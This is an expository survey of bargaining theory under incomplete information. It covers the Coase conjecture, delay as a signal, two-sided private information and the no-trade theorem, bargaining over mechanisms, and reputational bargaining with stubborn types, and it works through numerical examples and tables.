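Suppose the buyer's value is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the interest rate is 10 per cent a year and the players take turns each week. If only buyers with values above some level b made serious offers, the seller would learn from such an offer that the value was at least b, and she could hold out for about half of b, as she would if she knew the value was b. If the buyer stayed silent, she would infer that his value was at most b, and her next price would be only about 6 per cent of b. A buyer whose value is b would therefore rather wait a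 week than make a serious offer, whatever b is. Ausubel and colleagues compare him to a suspect who has the right to remain silent.

Silence doesn't require very short rounds. In the uniform example, it is the outcome whenever the discount factor is above about 0.839. At an annual interest rate of 10 per cent, each round could last up to 21 months.

Since the buyer wastes his turns, the talks resemble those in which only the seller makes offers, but with rounds twice as long. If the seller names a price every week, she opens at 0.042, and half of all buyers have bought after 16 weeks. If she and the buyer alternate weeks, she opens at about 0.058, and half have bought after 22 weeks. She earns more when they alternate, about 0.029 instead of 0.021, because she has fewer chances to undercut her own price.

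### A voice that makes the talks longer

The buyer does eventually speak when there is a gap, but this need not save time either. Take the earlier example in which the good is worth 3 to the buyer with 80 per cent probability and 1 otherwise, and δ is 0.9. Ausubel and Deneckere solved this kind of game in 1998 with another restriction on beliefs, assuming that a low-value buyer is far more likely than a high-value buyer to make an unexpected move by mistake. After an unexpected move, the seller therefore assumes that the buyer's value is low unless a high-value buyer would have lost nothing by making the same move.

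The next table compares the resulting talks with those in which the seller makes every offer.

| Round | Seller makes every offer | The two sides take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | she asks 1.54 | she asks 1.51 |
| 2 | she asks 1.38 | he makes an offer that she is sure to refuse |
| 3 | she asks 1.20 | she asks 1.16 |
| 4 | she asks 1, and he accepts | he makes an offer that she is sure to refuse |
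| 5 | | she asks 0.73 |
| 6 | | he offers 0.47, and she accepts |
| Seller's average gain | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Share of possible gains | 94% | 91% |

The final offer of 0.47 is what a buyer with a value of 1 would offer if the seller knew his value. High-value buyers pay a little less than before, because they can wait for that offer. But the talks may last six rounds instead of four, and nobody buys in rounds 2 and 4. Letting the buyer make offers too increases his share of the gains from trade but slightly reduces the total.

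A low-value buyer can't reach a deal sooner by making a good early offer, because a high-value buyer would copy it. He can only make offers the seller will reject and wait for her to lower her price. A high-value buyer who doesn't want to accept the current price can do the same or make an offer that reveals his high value. The seller will soon lower her price, so he prefers to wait.

Ausubel and colleagues conclude that bargaining does not always become more efficient as the informed side, here the buyer, gains power. Sharing the offers equally can cause more delay than letting the seller make them all. If the buyer makes every offer, there is no delay, because he immediately offers the seller her cost, as he would if he could make only one offer. The outcome is also nearly efficient if he makes almost all the offers and both sides are patient.

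One exception arises when the seller is very confident that the buyer's value is high. If she makes every offer, the number of rounds keeps growing as her confidence rises. If offers alternate, she could get only 1.58 even from a buyer whose value she knew to be 3, which limits how high she can start. In this example, talks with alternating offers always end within eight rounds, while a seller who makes every offer and is 99.9 per cent sure of a value of 3 may need ten.

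With alternating offers, too, the number of rounds stays limited no matter how patient the players are, so if they made offers daily, the negotiation would last only days. But the price would fall to about 0.5 instead of 1.

### Waiting as a signal

In the games so far, a player who refuses an offer waits only until the next round. In Anat Admati and Motty Perry's 1987 model, a player who refuses chooses how long to wait before making a counteroffer, and neither side can make an offer in the meantime. Nobody waits longer than necessary when both sides know each other's preferences, but a player with a secret may want to.

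The players again have monthly costs of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, and the prior probability that player 2 is weak is 0.7. Player 1 again demands the whole pie. To prove that he is strong, player 2 needs a combination of waiting and conceding that a weak player would not want to copy. If he waits Δ months and offers b, a weak player would lose b + 0.20Δ by doing the same, so this sum must be at least 1.

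In Rubinstein's version, he waits one month and concedes 0.80. If he can choose how long to wait, each further month lets him concede 0.20 less, and he loses only 0.05 from the delay. He therefore waits as long as waiting helps, which is 1/cw, or five months, and then offers nothing. Player 1 accepts because she now knows he is strong.

The strong player 2 ends up with 0.75, compared with 0.15 in Rubinstein's version. Player 1 gets nothing from him and has lost 0.50 by waiting, so her average gain falls from 0.91 to 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.55. On average, the players lose 0.225 of the pie to delay, up from 0.045. Faster offers would not shorten the wait, because it takes five months to deter a weak player. In Rubinstein's version, the wait lasts one round, so it approaches zero as the rounds get shorter.

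The same thing happens with private valuations, if the seller thinks a high value likely enough. Suppose the buyer's value is 3 or 1, the interest rate is 10 per cent and the minimum time between offers is very short. The seller asks 1.5, and a high-value buyer accepts. A low-value buyer waits until he can credibly offer 0.5. The wait has to make a high-value buyer indifferent between the two prices:

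3 − 1.5 = e^(−0.1T)(3 − 0.5).

This gives T of about 5.1 years.

Such a long wait depends on the buyer's ability to cut off communication. As soon as he chooses it, the seller knows that his value is 1. Both then know they would be better off trading immediately at 0.5, but the buyer has committed not to hear any offer until the five years have passed. If the two sides could resume talks early, a high-value buyer would also announce a long wait and then take the lower price. Admati and Perry discuss this problem, and Ausubel and colleagues consider the commitment a serious drawback of an otherwise intuitive result. In their own game with alternating offers, where the buyer can't refuse to listen, the two types never separate through their offers.

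Starkov (2022), in *Only Time Will Tell*, found that delay can still signal some information without commitment, using a general model that also covers bargaining. The weakest type sometimes gives up and reveals itself, and sometimes keeps acting like the stronger types. So the longer an informed player holds out, the less likely he is to be the weakest type. However, holding out never fully proves that he is strong, and it does not distinguish the stronger types from one another.

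Starkov's result requires that the other side never reconsider a type it has ruled out. Martin Osborne and Rubinstein named this condition "never dissuaded once convinced". Without it, an informed player could prove his type at once and then keep up the behaviour that proved it, even though it hurts him, for fear that the other side would otherwise stop believing him. Starkov doubts that this threat of disbelief is reasonable when the type cannot change.

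### The dispute over stationarity

Gul and Sonnenschein took their result to mean that uncertainty about one side's preferences can't explain substantial delay when offers are frequent. They considered equilibria such as the three-month dispute unreasonable. In these equilibria, a player who proposes any compromise gets a worse deal as a result. In the game with fixed costs, a version of their argument limits the talks to two rounds if player 2's strategies are stationary.

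Binmore and colleagues doubted Gul and Sonnenschein's conclusion, pointing out that it depends heavily on stationarity. People often defend stationarity as a preference for simple behaviour, but it also restricts what players can learn from each other's conduct. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to propose an equal split, but player 1 has demanded 60 per cent every time. Stationarity requires player 2 to keep expecting an equal split in the next round, however often this has happened. Binmore and colleagues saw no good reason to impose such a belief.

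When the seller made every offer, this assumption followed from the model if there was a gap. It matters more with alternating offers because the buyer can make unexpected proposals, and the seller's interpretation of them can support other equilibria even when both sides know that a trade is worthwhile.

Ausubel and Deneckere's later work offers some support for Gul and Sonnenschein. In their example with two possible values and a gap, they assumed only that the seller does not, without good reason, treat surprises as signs of a high value, rather than assuming stationarity. For almost every prior, this left a single outcome, in which the buyer's acceptance rule was stationary and delay vanished as the rounds became shorter. The argument against long delays can therefore rest on a restriction on beliefs that is easier to defend than stationarity. But the result does not extend to the case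 without a gap, where long delays remain possible in non-stationary equilibria.

Binmore and colleagues thought that uncertainty about how rational an opponent is was probably at least as important a cause of delays in real bargaining as private information about preferences.

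## Repeated offers when both sides have secrets

When only the buyer has a secret and both sides follow stationary strategies, frequent offers lead to quick agreement. If the seller has a secret too, the same assumptions can lead to almost no trade.

Suppose the seller makes every offer, there is no last round, and the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost. The buyer can't tell whether a high price reflects a high cost or a bluff. Cramton found an equilibrium of this game in 1984.

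### How a seller proves that her cost is high

In Cramton's equilibrium, every seller eventually reveals her cost through the price she asks. Sellers with low costs do so in the first round by making a serious offer, one that some buyers will accept. The price rises with the seller's cost, so the buyer can work out the cost from the price. If he refuses, the two sides continue as in the one-sided game, and the seller lowers her price each round.

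A seller wants the buyer to overestimate her cost, because he would then expect higher prices later and pay more now. But fewer buyers accept a higher price, so it makes delay more likely, and a low-cost seller loses more from delay. Prices have to rise steeply with cost to discourage low-cost sellers from imitating high-cost ones. Most sellers therefore ask more than they would if the buyer knew their cost.

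When a seller's cost reaches a certain level, the price the seller asks is so high that no buyer accepts it. Sellers with even higher costs cannot distinguish themselves by asking for more, because the buyer would refuse any higher price too, so they all ask an unacceptable price and wait. In the next round, the sellers with the lowest costs in this group make serious offers, while the rest wait again.

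Cramton works out an example in which the seller's cost is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the buyer's value is evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5, and both discount factors are 0.75.

| Seller's cost | Round of her first serious offer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.52 to 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | 3 |
| above 0.80 | 4 or 5 |

A seller with no costs first asks 0.56 and then 0.50, which every buyer accepts. Sellers with costs up to 0.14 have no reason to bluff, because the buyer expects a second price of 0.50 from any of them. Sellers with costs above 0.14 ask for more because they fear being imitated.

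The equilibrium also depends on how the buyer interprets unexpected prices. A high-cost seller might be tempted to open with a low price, sell to a few eager buyers and then raise the price. Cramton rules this out by assuming that a buyer who sees inconsistent prices believes the one that suggests the lower cost.

The two sides eventually trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, but the delay reduces their gains. Cramton puts the loss at about a quarter of the possible gains in a typical example. When cost and value are both evenly spread between 0 and 1, he reports a loss of at least 32 per cent, twice the 16 per cent lost under the best possible procedure.

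Sellers reveal their costs sooner when delay is more expensive, because they then lose more by bluffing. In Cramton's examples, a higher cost of delay always helps the seller and hurts the buyer, so the seller would prefer long gaps between offers. Cramton also finds that the side making the offers gets a smaller share of the gains as the two ranges of values overlap more. A bargainer who is very unsure whether a deal is possible may therefore do better by letting the other side make the offers.

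### Why trade can disappear

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are both evenly spread between 0 and 1, the seller makes an offer every week, and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year. A seller with no costs reveals this in the first round. She opens at 0.042 and earns 0.021 on average, as in the one-sided game.

A seller with a cost of 0.5 never sells for less than 0.5, so a zero-cost seller who copied her would earn at least 0.5 on every sale. The zero-cost seller expects to earn 0.021 without copying. To make copying unattractive, the higher-cost seller's chance of a sale, discounted for delay, can therefore be at most 0.021/0.5, or 4.2 per cent. Half of all buyers value the good at more than 0.5. To sell to all of them on the same day, the higher-cost seller would have to wait about 25 years.

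More frequent offers make this worse because they reduce the zero-cost seller's profit. She then has more to gain by copying others, and only a longer delay will deter her. Ausubel and Deneckere (1992), in *Durable Goods Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, proved that if the lowest-cost seller's opening price approaches her cost, the overall chance of trade must approach zero. Ausubel and colleagues point out that when the seller's cost and the buyer's value have the same range, this "no-trade theorem" applies to Cramton's equilibrium and to a similar one that In-Koo Cho described in 1990.

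The argument behind the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem gives the size of the loss. Let Q(s) be the discounted chance that a seller with cost s makes a sale, and let U(s) be her expected profit. Since the profit is zero at a cost of 1, that argument gives

U(0) = ∫₀¹ Q(s) ds.

The average discounted chance of trade therefore equals the zero-cost seller's profit, which is only 2.1 per cent with weekly offers. This chance would be 50 per cent if the two sides traded immediately whenever a deal was worthwhile. If the highest-cost seller and the lowest-value buyer gain nothing, the gain per trade averages 1/2 for these distributions, so the total gain is half of U(0).

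The next table compares this with the case in which the buyer knows the seller's cost, using the same draws of cost and value for both.

| Offers | Share of possible gains if both know the seller's cost | Share if only the seller knows it |
|---|---|---|
| One only | 75% | 75% |
| About one a year (δ = 0.9) | 88% | 36% |
| Weekly | 98% | 6% |
| Daily | 99% | 2% |

Whether the buyer knew the seller's cost made no difference with a single offer, but with daily offers it determines whether the two sides realise nearly all the gains from trade or almost none. If the buyer knows the cost, a zero-cost seller can't pretend to have a higher one, so her low profit doesn't affect other sellers. If he doesn't know it, every other seller has to wait long enough to deter her from imitating them.

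The theorem requires the buyer's values and the seller's costs to have the same range. If the buyer's value instead runs from 0.5 to 1.5, a zero-cost seller can always get about 0.5, so sellers with higher costs don't need to wait as long. A deal is then worthwhile 87.5 per cent of the time, but when offers are frequent, the average discounted chance of trade still can't be much above 50 per cent.

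### Equilibria with slower price cuts

Trade collapses because a seller who reveals a low cost earns almost nothing. She can earn more if the buyer expects her to lower her price slowly.

In what Ausubel and Deneckere call the monopoly equilibrium, a seller with cost s opens at about (1 + s)/2, the price she would choose if she could make only one offer, and then lowers it very slowly. The price reveals her cost, but no seller wants to copy another's price, because each is already asking the price that suits her best. The threat from the one-sided game can keep her to this path. If she cut the price faster, the buyer would expect it to collapse and would wait. The two sides realise about 75 per cent of the possible gains, however often she can make offers. Ausubel and Deneckere note that this kind of equilibrium is close to what would happen if the seller rented out the good instead of selling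 it. A landlord can charge the same rent every month without worrying about undercutting her own later sales.

Sealed offers realised 84 per cent of the gains, but only if the two sides could commit to stopping after a failed attempt. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1993 that repeated offers can come arbitrarily close to the same result without that commitment. In the uniform example, this is possible whether the seller or the buyer makes all the offers. Trades with a gain below 1/4, which never happen under the sealed-offer rules, happen so late under repeated offers that they are worth almost nothing.

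The proposer affects which other divisions are possible. If the seller makes the offers, the two sides can approach any efficient outcome that gives her gains at least as much weight as the buyer's. If the buyer makes the offers, the same is true with the roles reversed. Alternating offers allow both kinds of outcome. These results hold beyond the uniform case under a regularity condition on the two distributions.

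The inability to commit therefore need not reduce the gains from trade any further than private information already does. But the same game, with secrets and daily offers unchanged, has equilibria that realise 2, 75 or 84 per cent of the possible gains. Ausubel and colleagues know of few results that help to choose between them.

### Silence as the opening move

Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) avoids the collapse of trade in a different way, by letting either side make the first offer and letting each wait as long as it likes before speaking. In Admati and Perry's model, a buyer proved that his value was low by staying silent. Cramton extends that model to secrets on both sides and a continuous range of values.

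In his equilibrium, the side with more to gain speaks first. For costs and values evenly spread between 0 and 1, a seller with a cost s below 1/2 waits

T = −(4/3r) ln(1 − 2s)

years before making an offer, where r is the annual interest rate and there is almost no minimum time between offers. A buyer with value v follows the same rule with 1 − v in place of s. As the silence continues, each side becomes more pessimistic, because an opponent with a lot to gain would already have spoken.

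The first offer reveals the cost or value of whoever makes it. A seller who offers first sets a price halfway between her cost and the lowest value at which she expects a buyer to accept. A buyer with a lower value waits until she can be sure what the good is worth to him, then offers a price halfway between her cost and his value. She accepts, so the two sides never exchange more than two offers.

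In one example, a seller has a cost of 0.1, a buyer has a value of 0.4 and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The seller waits three years and then asks for 0.40. A buyer with a value of 0.7 or more would accept at once. This buyer waits another 6.9 years and offers 0.25, which the seller accepts. By then, their joint gain of 0.3 has lost 63 per cent of its value.

If no deal is possible, one side eventually infers this from the other's silence. A seller with a cost of 0.6 leaves after about 21 years, because any buyer who valued the good at more than 0.6 would have made an offer by then.

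The two sides realise 56 per cent of the possible gains, a third less than with sealed offers. But sellers with costs above 0.57 prefer the waiting contest, because they rarely or never sell under the sealed-offer rules. By symmetry, so do buyers with values below 0.43. Changing the minimum time between offers from a day to a minute alters the payoffs by less than 0.1 per cent.

The contest still needs some commitment, because a seller who has named a price cannot lower it until the buyer replies, even though she can infer from his silence that it is too high. Cramton suggests that she might not lower it even if she could, because the buyer would see a voluntary cut as a sign of weakness and demand more. He acknowledges that the same reasoning can support many other equilibria and presents his own as one form that rational bargaining might take. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023), who study another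 way to trade without commitment whenever a deal is worthwhile, point out that Cramton's equilibrium has an explicit formula only for uniform distributions.

### Two types and two prices

Kalyan Chatterjee and Larry Samuelson simplified the problem in 1987 by giving each side two possible types and allowing only two prices. The rug from the earlier examples, which costs the seller 0 or 8 and is worth 2 or 10 to the buyer, fits this pattern if the prices are 2 and 8. A seller with a cost of 8 can never accept 2, and a buyer with a value of 2 can never pay 8. A seller with a cost of 0 would accept 2 if she had to, but she would rather pretend her cost is 8 and hold out for the higher price. Likewise, a buyer with a value of 10 would rather pretend his value is 2 and hold out for the lower price.

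These softer types give way with some probability in each round, so every refusal makes the other side a little more certain that its opponent is tough. Both players can make offers in this model, but Cramton notes that it isn't clear how to extend the analysis to a continuous range of values.

### Fixed costs of delay

If each round costs a player a fixed fee, delay can't reveal how much that player values the good, because the player pays the same fee whatever that value is. Motty Perry studied this case in 1986, with private values on both sides and known fees.

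If the fees differ, the game has a single equilibrium. If the player with the lower fee goes first, they name the price they would choose if they could make only one offer, and the other player accepts or the talks end. If the player with the higher fee goes first, they leave without making an offer, even if a deal would be worthwhile.

The talks end after a refusal for much the same reason as they do when the buyer can go elsewhere. If the seller has the lower fee, the buyer with the lowest remaining value could never recover his own fee by staying, so he would leave, and so would each buyer with a higher value, in turn.

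In the uniform example, a seller with the lower fee and the first turn asks (1 + s)/2, and the two sides realise 75 per cent of the gains. There is no delay and only one equilibrium, but they lose every trade that the price rules out. Perry's result depends on there being no discounting at all. When bargainers face both fees and discounting, Cramton finds that they give up if they expect the remaining gains to be too small.

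### When both sides hide their patience

The theorem that ruled out full efficiency doesn't apply when both values are known and only the discount factors are private. Joel Watson studied alternating offers in this setting in his 1998 paper *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*.

His main bounds come from Rubinstein's formula for players with known discount factors. A player does no worse than if everyone knew that they were their least patient type and their opponent was the most patient type, and no better than in the opposite case. If each discount factor is either 0.90 or 0.95, the first proposer's share of the pie lies between 0.34 and 0.69.

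The bounds also limit the loss from delay. The first proposer is sure of at least 0.34 and the responder of at least 0.31, so waiting can destroy at most about a third of the pie. If the possible discount factors are closer together, the two guarantees add up to more, so less can be lost. Losses from delay are not limited in this way when the private information is about values, since the players may not even know whether there is a pie to divide.

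### When each side almost knows the other's value

In the models so far, the two values are independent, but in practice the same facts often affect both. Anton Tsoy's *Alternating-offer bargaining with the global games information structure* (2018) considers values that are almost perfectly correlated, so each side can closely estimate the other's value from its own.

Suppose the buyer's value is always between 19 and 21 more than the seller's cost. A seller with a cost of 40 knows the buyer's value is between 59 and 61. But a buyer with a value of 61 thinks the seller's cost might be 42, and a seller with a cost of 42 thinks the buyer's value might be 63. Following this chain far enough leads to almost any pair of values, so the two sides know a lot about each other but have very little common ground about what the other side thinks.

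This is enough for delay to persist in some equilibria. A buyer can still gain by pretending that his value is slightly lower, and the seller has to allow for this when she interprets his refusal. Knowing the other side's value almost exactly is therefore different from that value being common knowledge.

### When an offer can be a whole procedure

In nearly all of these models, an offer is a single price. Real negotiators can also propose a menu of options, an arbitrator, a deadline or a rule such as "I divide and you choose". *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski 2022) describes talks over a pension plan at three Ontario universities. The universities cared only about the total cost and didn't know which benefits the staff and faculty valued most, so they proposed a menu and let the other side pick.

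Pęski first considers the case where only one player has private information. Two players must decide who gets a good and how much money changes hands. In each round, one of them is randomly chosen to propose any procedure for deciding this, and if the other accepts, both must carry it out. A player's probability of being chosen measures their bargaining power.

Menus can overturn the Coase conjecture. Take the earlier example of a seller with no costs who makes every offer to a buyer whose value is 3 with 80 per cent probability and 1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, she earned 1.27 when she could offer only one price at a time. Suppose she can now let him choose between buying at 3 and ending the talks without a sale. The seller would never ask less than 1, so a buyer with a value of 1 gains nothing from further talks and agrees to end them, for a token payment if necessary. Only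 a buyer with a value of 3 would refuse both options, so she would respond to a refusal by asking 3 again, and such a buyer may as well buy now.

She earns 2.4, as much as if she could make only one offer. If she were 99.9 per cent sure of the high value, she would earn about 3, so a small doubt has only a small effect. With daily single-price offers, by contrast, she opened at about 1.01. Pęski credits an earlier version of this result, for two types, to a 1998 paper by Wang.

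If both players can be selected, the uninformed player gets exactly their random-monopoly payoff. This is the probability that they are selected to propose, multiplied by what they would earn if they owned the good and could name one take-it-or-leave-it price. Suppose the two have equal bargaining power and the good is worth 1 to the uninformed player. In equilibrium, the informed player receives a 50 per cent chance of getting the good and chooses one of three options:

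- sell that chance to the uninformed player for 0.5;
- keep it and pay nothing;
- buy the other 50 per cent at the price that is best for the uninformed player.

One player proposes this menu in the first round and the other accepts it. The uninformed player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and so is the informed player's unless two prices are equally good for the uninformed player.

Single-price offers allowed many equilibria because the uninformed player could take an unexpected offer as a sign of weakness and refuse it, hoping for better terms. When menus are allowed, an informed player can protect themselves by offering a choice of several, one for each price the uninformed player might prefer. Whatever the uninformed player concludes from the offer, one of the menus is worth accepting.

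The result depends on both sides keeping to the agreement. After a buyer with a value of 1 chooses to end the talks, both sides know a sale would still be worthwhile. Pęski also considers a version in which the players can renegotiate if both agree, and finds that this can't reduce the uninformed player's payoff.

### When both sides have secrets and can propose procedures

Pęski (2024) extends the model to private information on both sides, with two possible values for each player. Every type of each player gets at least their random-monopoly payoff, whatever the discount factor.

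Suppose a sister and a brother have inherited a painting and are equally likely to make each proposal. The painting is worth 2 to her with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. It is worth 3 to him with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. If she owned the painting and it was worth 2 to her, she would ask 3. He would buy it with probability 1/3, so she would get 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 2.33 on average. Half of this, 1.17, is her random-monopoly payoff. The table shows the same calculation for every type.

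| Player and value | Probability | Payoff as owner | Random-monopoly payoff | Payoff under the deal described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister, 0 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Sister, 2 | 2/3 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Brother, 1 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Brother, 3 | 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

On average, these guarantees give the sister 0.94 and the brother 1.06, for a total of 2. The painting would be worth 2.11 if it always went to the person who valued it more, so the guarantees leave 0.11 unassigned.

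The unassigned gain comes from the sister's choice of price when the painting is worth nothing to her. As its owner, she would earn 1 on average whether she asked 1 or 3. If she asked 1, her brother would always buy, and he would get the extra gain when his value was 3. If she asked 3, nobody would get it.

Pęski proves that as the players become more patient, all of the unassigned gain goes to the player whose lower possible value is smaller, which here is the sister. She can get it by proposing procedures that her brother will not refuse. In this example, one suitable deal is that whoever values the painting more takes it and pays the other person half of what it is worth to the buyer. They would reach the same deal if both values were known. A brother with a value of 3 does equally well by claiming a value of 1, and every other type does strictly better by reporting its value honestly.

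Full efficiency is possible here partly because neither sibling owns the painting at the start and each has only two possible values. With other probabilities, the painting sometimes goes to the sibling who values it less. But the unassigned gain is at most 6.25 per cent of the highest possible value, so the random-monopoly payoffs determine most of the division.

### How this compares with a fair division

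Roger Myerson approached the same problem from the opposite direction in 1984, in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*. He asked what a reasonable settlement should look like, without specifying who makes offers or when. His neutral solution extends Nash's bargaining solution to players with private information. It is the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies three principles:

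- The solution doesn't change if someone describes the same decision problem with different probabilities and payoffs.
- It remains consistent across closely related bargaining problems.
- If letting a coin toss decide who dictates the terms would be efficient, the result of doing so is a solution.

Pęski finds that when only one player has a secret and bargaining power is equal, the equilibrium coincides with Myerson's solution under a natural condition on the uninformed player's beliefs. Selfish bargainers then reach the same division that an ideal of fairness would give.

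When both sides have secrets and equal bargaining power, the equilibrium coincides with Myerson's solution only when the equilibrium always gives the good to the person who values it more, as it does for the siblings above. When the equilibrium sometimes gives the good to the person who values it less, Myerson's solution assigns the leftover gain to the other player, so in a similar dispute the brother would get it instead of the sister.

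In a later presentation, *Bargaining with Mechanisms and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (December 2024), Pęski reports that when the players are very patient, each type's payoff, not just each player's average payoff, is unique for almost all values and beliefs. The proof still covers only two possible values on each side. He suggests that it might extend to cases where one player has many possible values and the other has only two, if the lower of those two is below all of the first player's values, or to cases where one player's value can be verified.

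## Uncertainty about whether the other side will ever give way

A bargainer may know exactly what a deal is worth to both sides and still not know whether the other side will ever compromise. Theorists model this doubt by assuming the other side might be a stubborn type, who always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A normal player does whatever gets it the best outcome, which may include pretending to be stubborn.

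This uncertainty differs from doubt about a valuation because both sides know that agreement is worthwhile, so every delay is wasteful. Offers are also easier to interpret. When valuations are secret, a player can treat almost any surprising offer as a sign of weakness, and such inferences support many equilibria. Here, only a normal player would make an offer other than the stubborn demand, and the stubborn demand is never a surprise because a stubborn player is certain to make it. In *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) give this as the reason such models can have a single equilibrium even when both sides are uncertain.

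### When only one side may be stubborn

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that player 1 is stubborn and will never take less than 0.6 of the pie. Both know that player 2 is normal. If player 1 were certainly normal too, and they were equally patient, they would split the pie about equally. Roger Myerson showed in his 1991 textbook, *Game Theory*, that with this slight doubt, player 2 concedes 0.6 almost at once if the players can make offers frequently enough, whatever their relative patience. Player 1 therefore gets 0.6 even if he is normal. If the stubborn demand were 0.9, player 2 would likewise settle for 0.1.

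The proof begins by showing that player 2 can't hold out forever. He refuses 0.4 only if he expects player 1 to back down soon, and each time she doesn't, he becomes more convinced that she is stubborn. Let T be the latest date at which he could still be holding out, and suppose that only a short time remains before T. A normal player 1 can get 0.6 by insisting a little longer, so she won't settle for much less now. Player 2 can therefore hope for only slightly more than 0.4, and while he waits he forgoes interest on the 0.4 he could have taken. If both players have the same interest rate, he will wait through the first nine tenths of the remaining time only if he sees at least a one-in-three chance that player 1 will back down in that period.

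If she doesn't, the same reasoning applies to the first nine tenths of the time still left, and so on. The chance that she holds out through k of these stages is at most (2/3)^k. But the chance that she is stubborn is at least 1 per cent, so there can be no more than 11 stages. With frequent enough offers, any fixed length of time has room for more than 11 stages, so T must shrink towards zero.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, relate this result to the Coase conjecture, with the stubborn type in place of the lowest-value buyer. In both cases, a small chance of facing a tough opponent is enough to decide the price. However, Wolitzky points out that the argument fails if player 1 might be a type who insists on 0.6 for a while and later accepts anything. If player 2 thinks this type is more likely than a truly stubborn one, he has a reason to wait.

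### When both sides may be stubborn

Abreu and Gul let either player be stubborn. A normal player who changes her demand reveals that she is normal, while her opponent may still be stubborn. Like player 2 in Myerson's game, she then has to give way almost at once. Changing an offer therefore amounts to conceding, so a normal player only has to decide when to give up.

Abreu and Gul prove this for any procedure in which both sides can make offers frequently, even if one side makes them a hundred times as often as the other. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, the division depends on how quickly each side can reply, however short the delays are.

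Suppose both stubborn types demand 0.6 and the interest rate is 0.1, or 10 per cent a year. A player who concedes gets 0.4, so waiting costs her 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a year in lost interest. If her opponent concedes first, she gets 0.6 instead, a gain of 0.2. She is indifferent between waiting and conceding if her opponent's rate of concession, λ, satisfies

0.2λ = 0.04, so λ = 0.2.

At this rate, a player who is still holding out has about an 18 per cent chance of conceding within the next year. For demands α₁ and α₂ and interest rates r₁ and r₂, player 2's rate is

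λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

How fast player 2 concedes depends on player 1's interest rate because player 2's concessions make player 1 willing to wait. She would give up at once if he conceded more slowly, and would stop conceding if he conceded faster.

Only normal players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more stubborn she seems. (In Cramton's waiting contest over valuations, silence instead suggested that a player had little to gain.) If the initial probability that she is stubborn is z, it rises to ze^(0.2t) after t years, and reaches 1 after

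−ln z / 0.2 years.

That takes 23 years from a starting point of 0.01 and 11.5 years from 0.10.

In equilibrium, both players must become certain on the same date that the other is stubborn. If player 2 became certain first, he would concede immediately if he was normal. Player 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so player 2 would no longer be willing to wait. The player who would otherwise take longer to convince the other that he is stubborn must therefore concede at the start with some probability. If he doesn't concede, the other player thinks he is more likely to be stubborn, which lets him catch up. The players can't both concede at the start with positive probability, because each would prefer to wait a moment and see whether the other conceded.

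If both probabilities are 0.01, neither player needs to catch up, so neither concedes immediately. A normal player expects a payoff of 0.4, which is what she would get by conceding at the start, and delay destroys a fifth of the pie on average.

Now suppose the probability is 0.10 for player 1 and 0.01 for player 2. If player 2 concedes at once with probability F, the chance that he is stubborn, given that he has not conceded, is 0.01/(1 − F). This has to equal 0.10, so F is 0.9. A normal player 1 expects

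0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58,

and a normal player 2 expects 0.4.

### Equal doubt and unequal doubt

The next table gives the outcomes for several pairs of probabilities when every stubborn type demands 0.6 and offers are frequent. The gains are those of normal players.

| Chance that player 1 is stubborn | Chance that player 2 is stubborn | Chance that player 2 concedes at once | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain | Average length of the contest |
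|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | they split the pie | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | almost none |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 3 months |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 15 months |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.5 years |

With these fixed demands, the contest is longest on average when the two players are equally likely to be stubborn. If player 1's probability of being stubborn rises from 0.01 to 0.10 while player 2's stays at 0.01, the loss falls from 20 per cent of the pie to 2 per cent, because player 2 now usually gives up at the start. If player 2's probability also rises to 0.10, the loss returns to 20 per cent.

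Almost all of this loss comes from delay. The players fail to agree only if both are stubborn, which happens once in 10,000 cases when each player has a 0.01 probability of being stubborn.

The stubborn types also explain why there is only one equilibrium. Without them, neither player would ever become certain that the other would not concede, so nothing would determine which of them had to catch up. Either player could then give way at the start, with any probability.

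### Choosing a demand

A player's strength also depends on patience and on the size of the demand. Suppose each player is stubborn with probability 0.01, player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.5. The formula now gives concession rates of 0.4 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2. Player 2 would seem certain to be stubborn after 9.2 years and player 1 after 11.5, so to catch up she concedes at once with probability 0.60. His average gain is 0.46, compared with 0.40 when he demanded 0.6. His smaller demand makes conceding more attractive to her, so he has to concede at a higher rate to keep her waiting, and he therefore seems stubborn sooner if he holds out.

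Normal players therefore have a reason to be moderate. In Abreu and Gul's full model, stubborn types make many different demands, and each normal player chooses one type to imitate. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) found that laboratory subjects do this too. In the model, if there are enough different types and the probability of stubbornness shrinks to zero at the same rate on both sides, delay disappears. Player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), the share she would get in Rubinstein's game with very short rounds.

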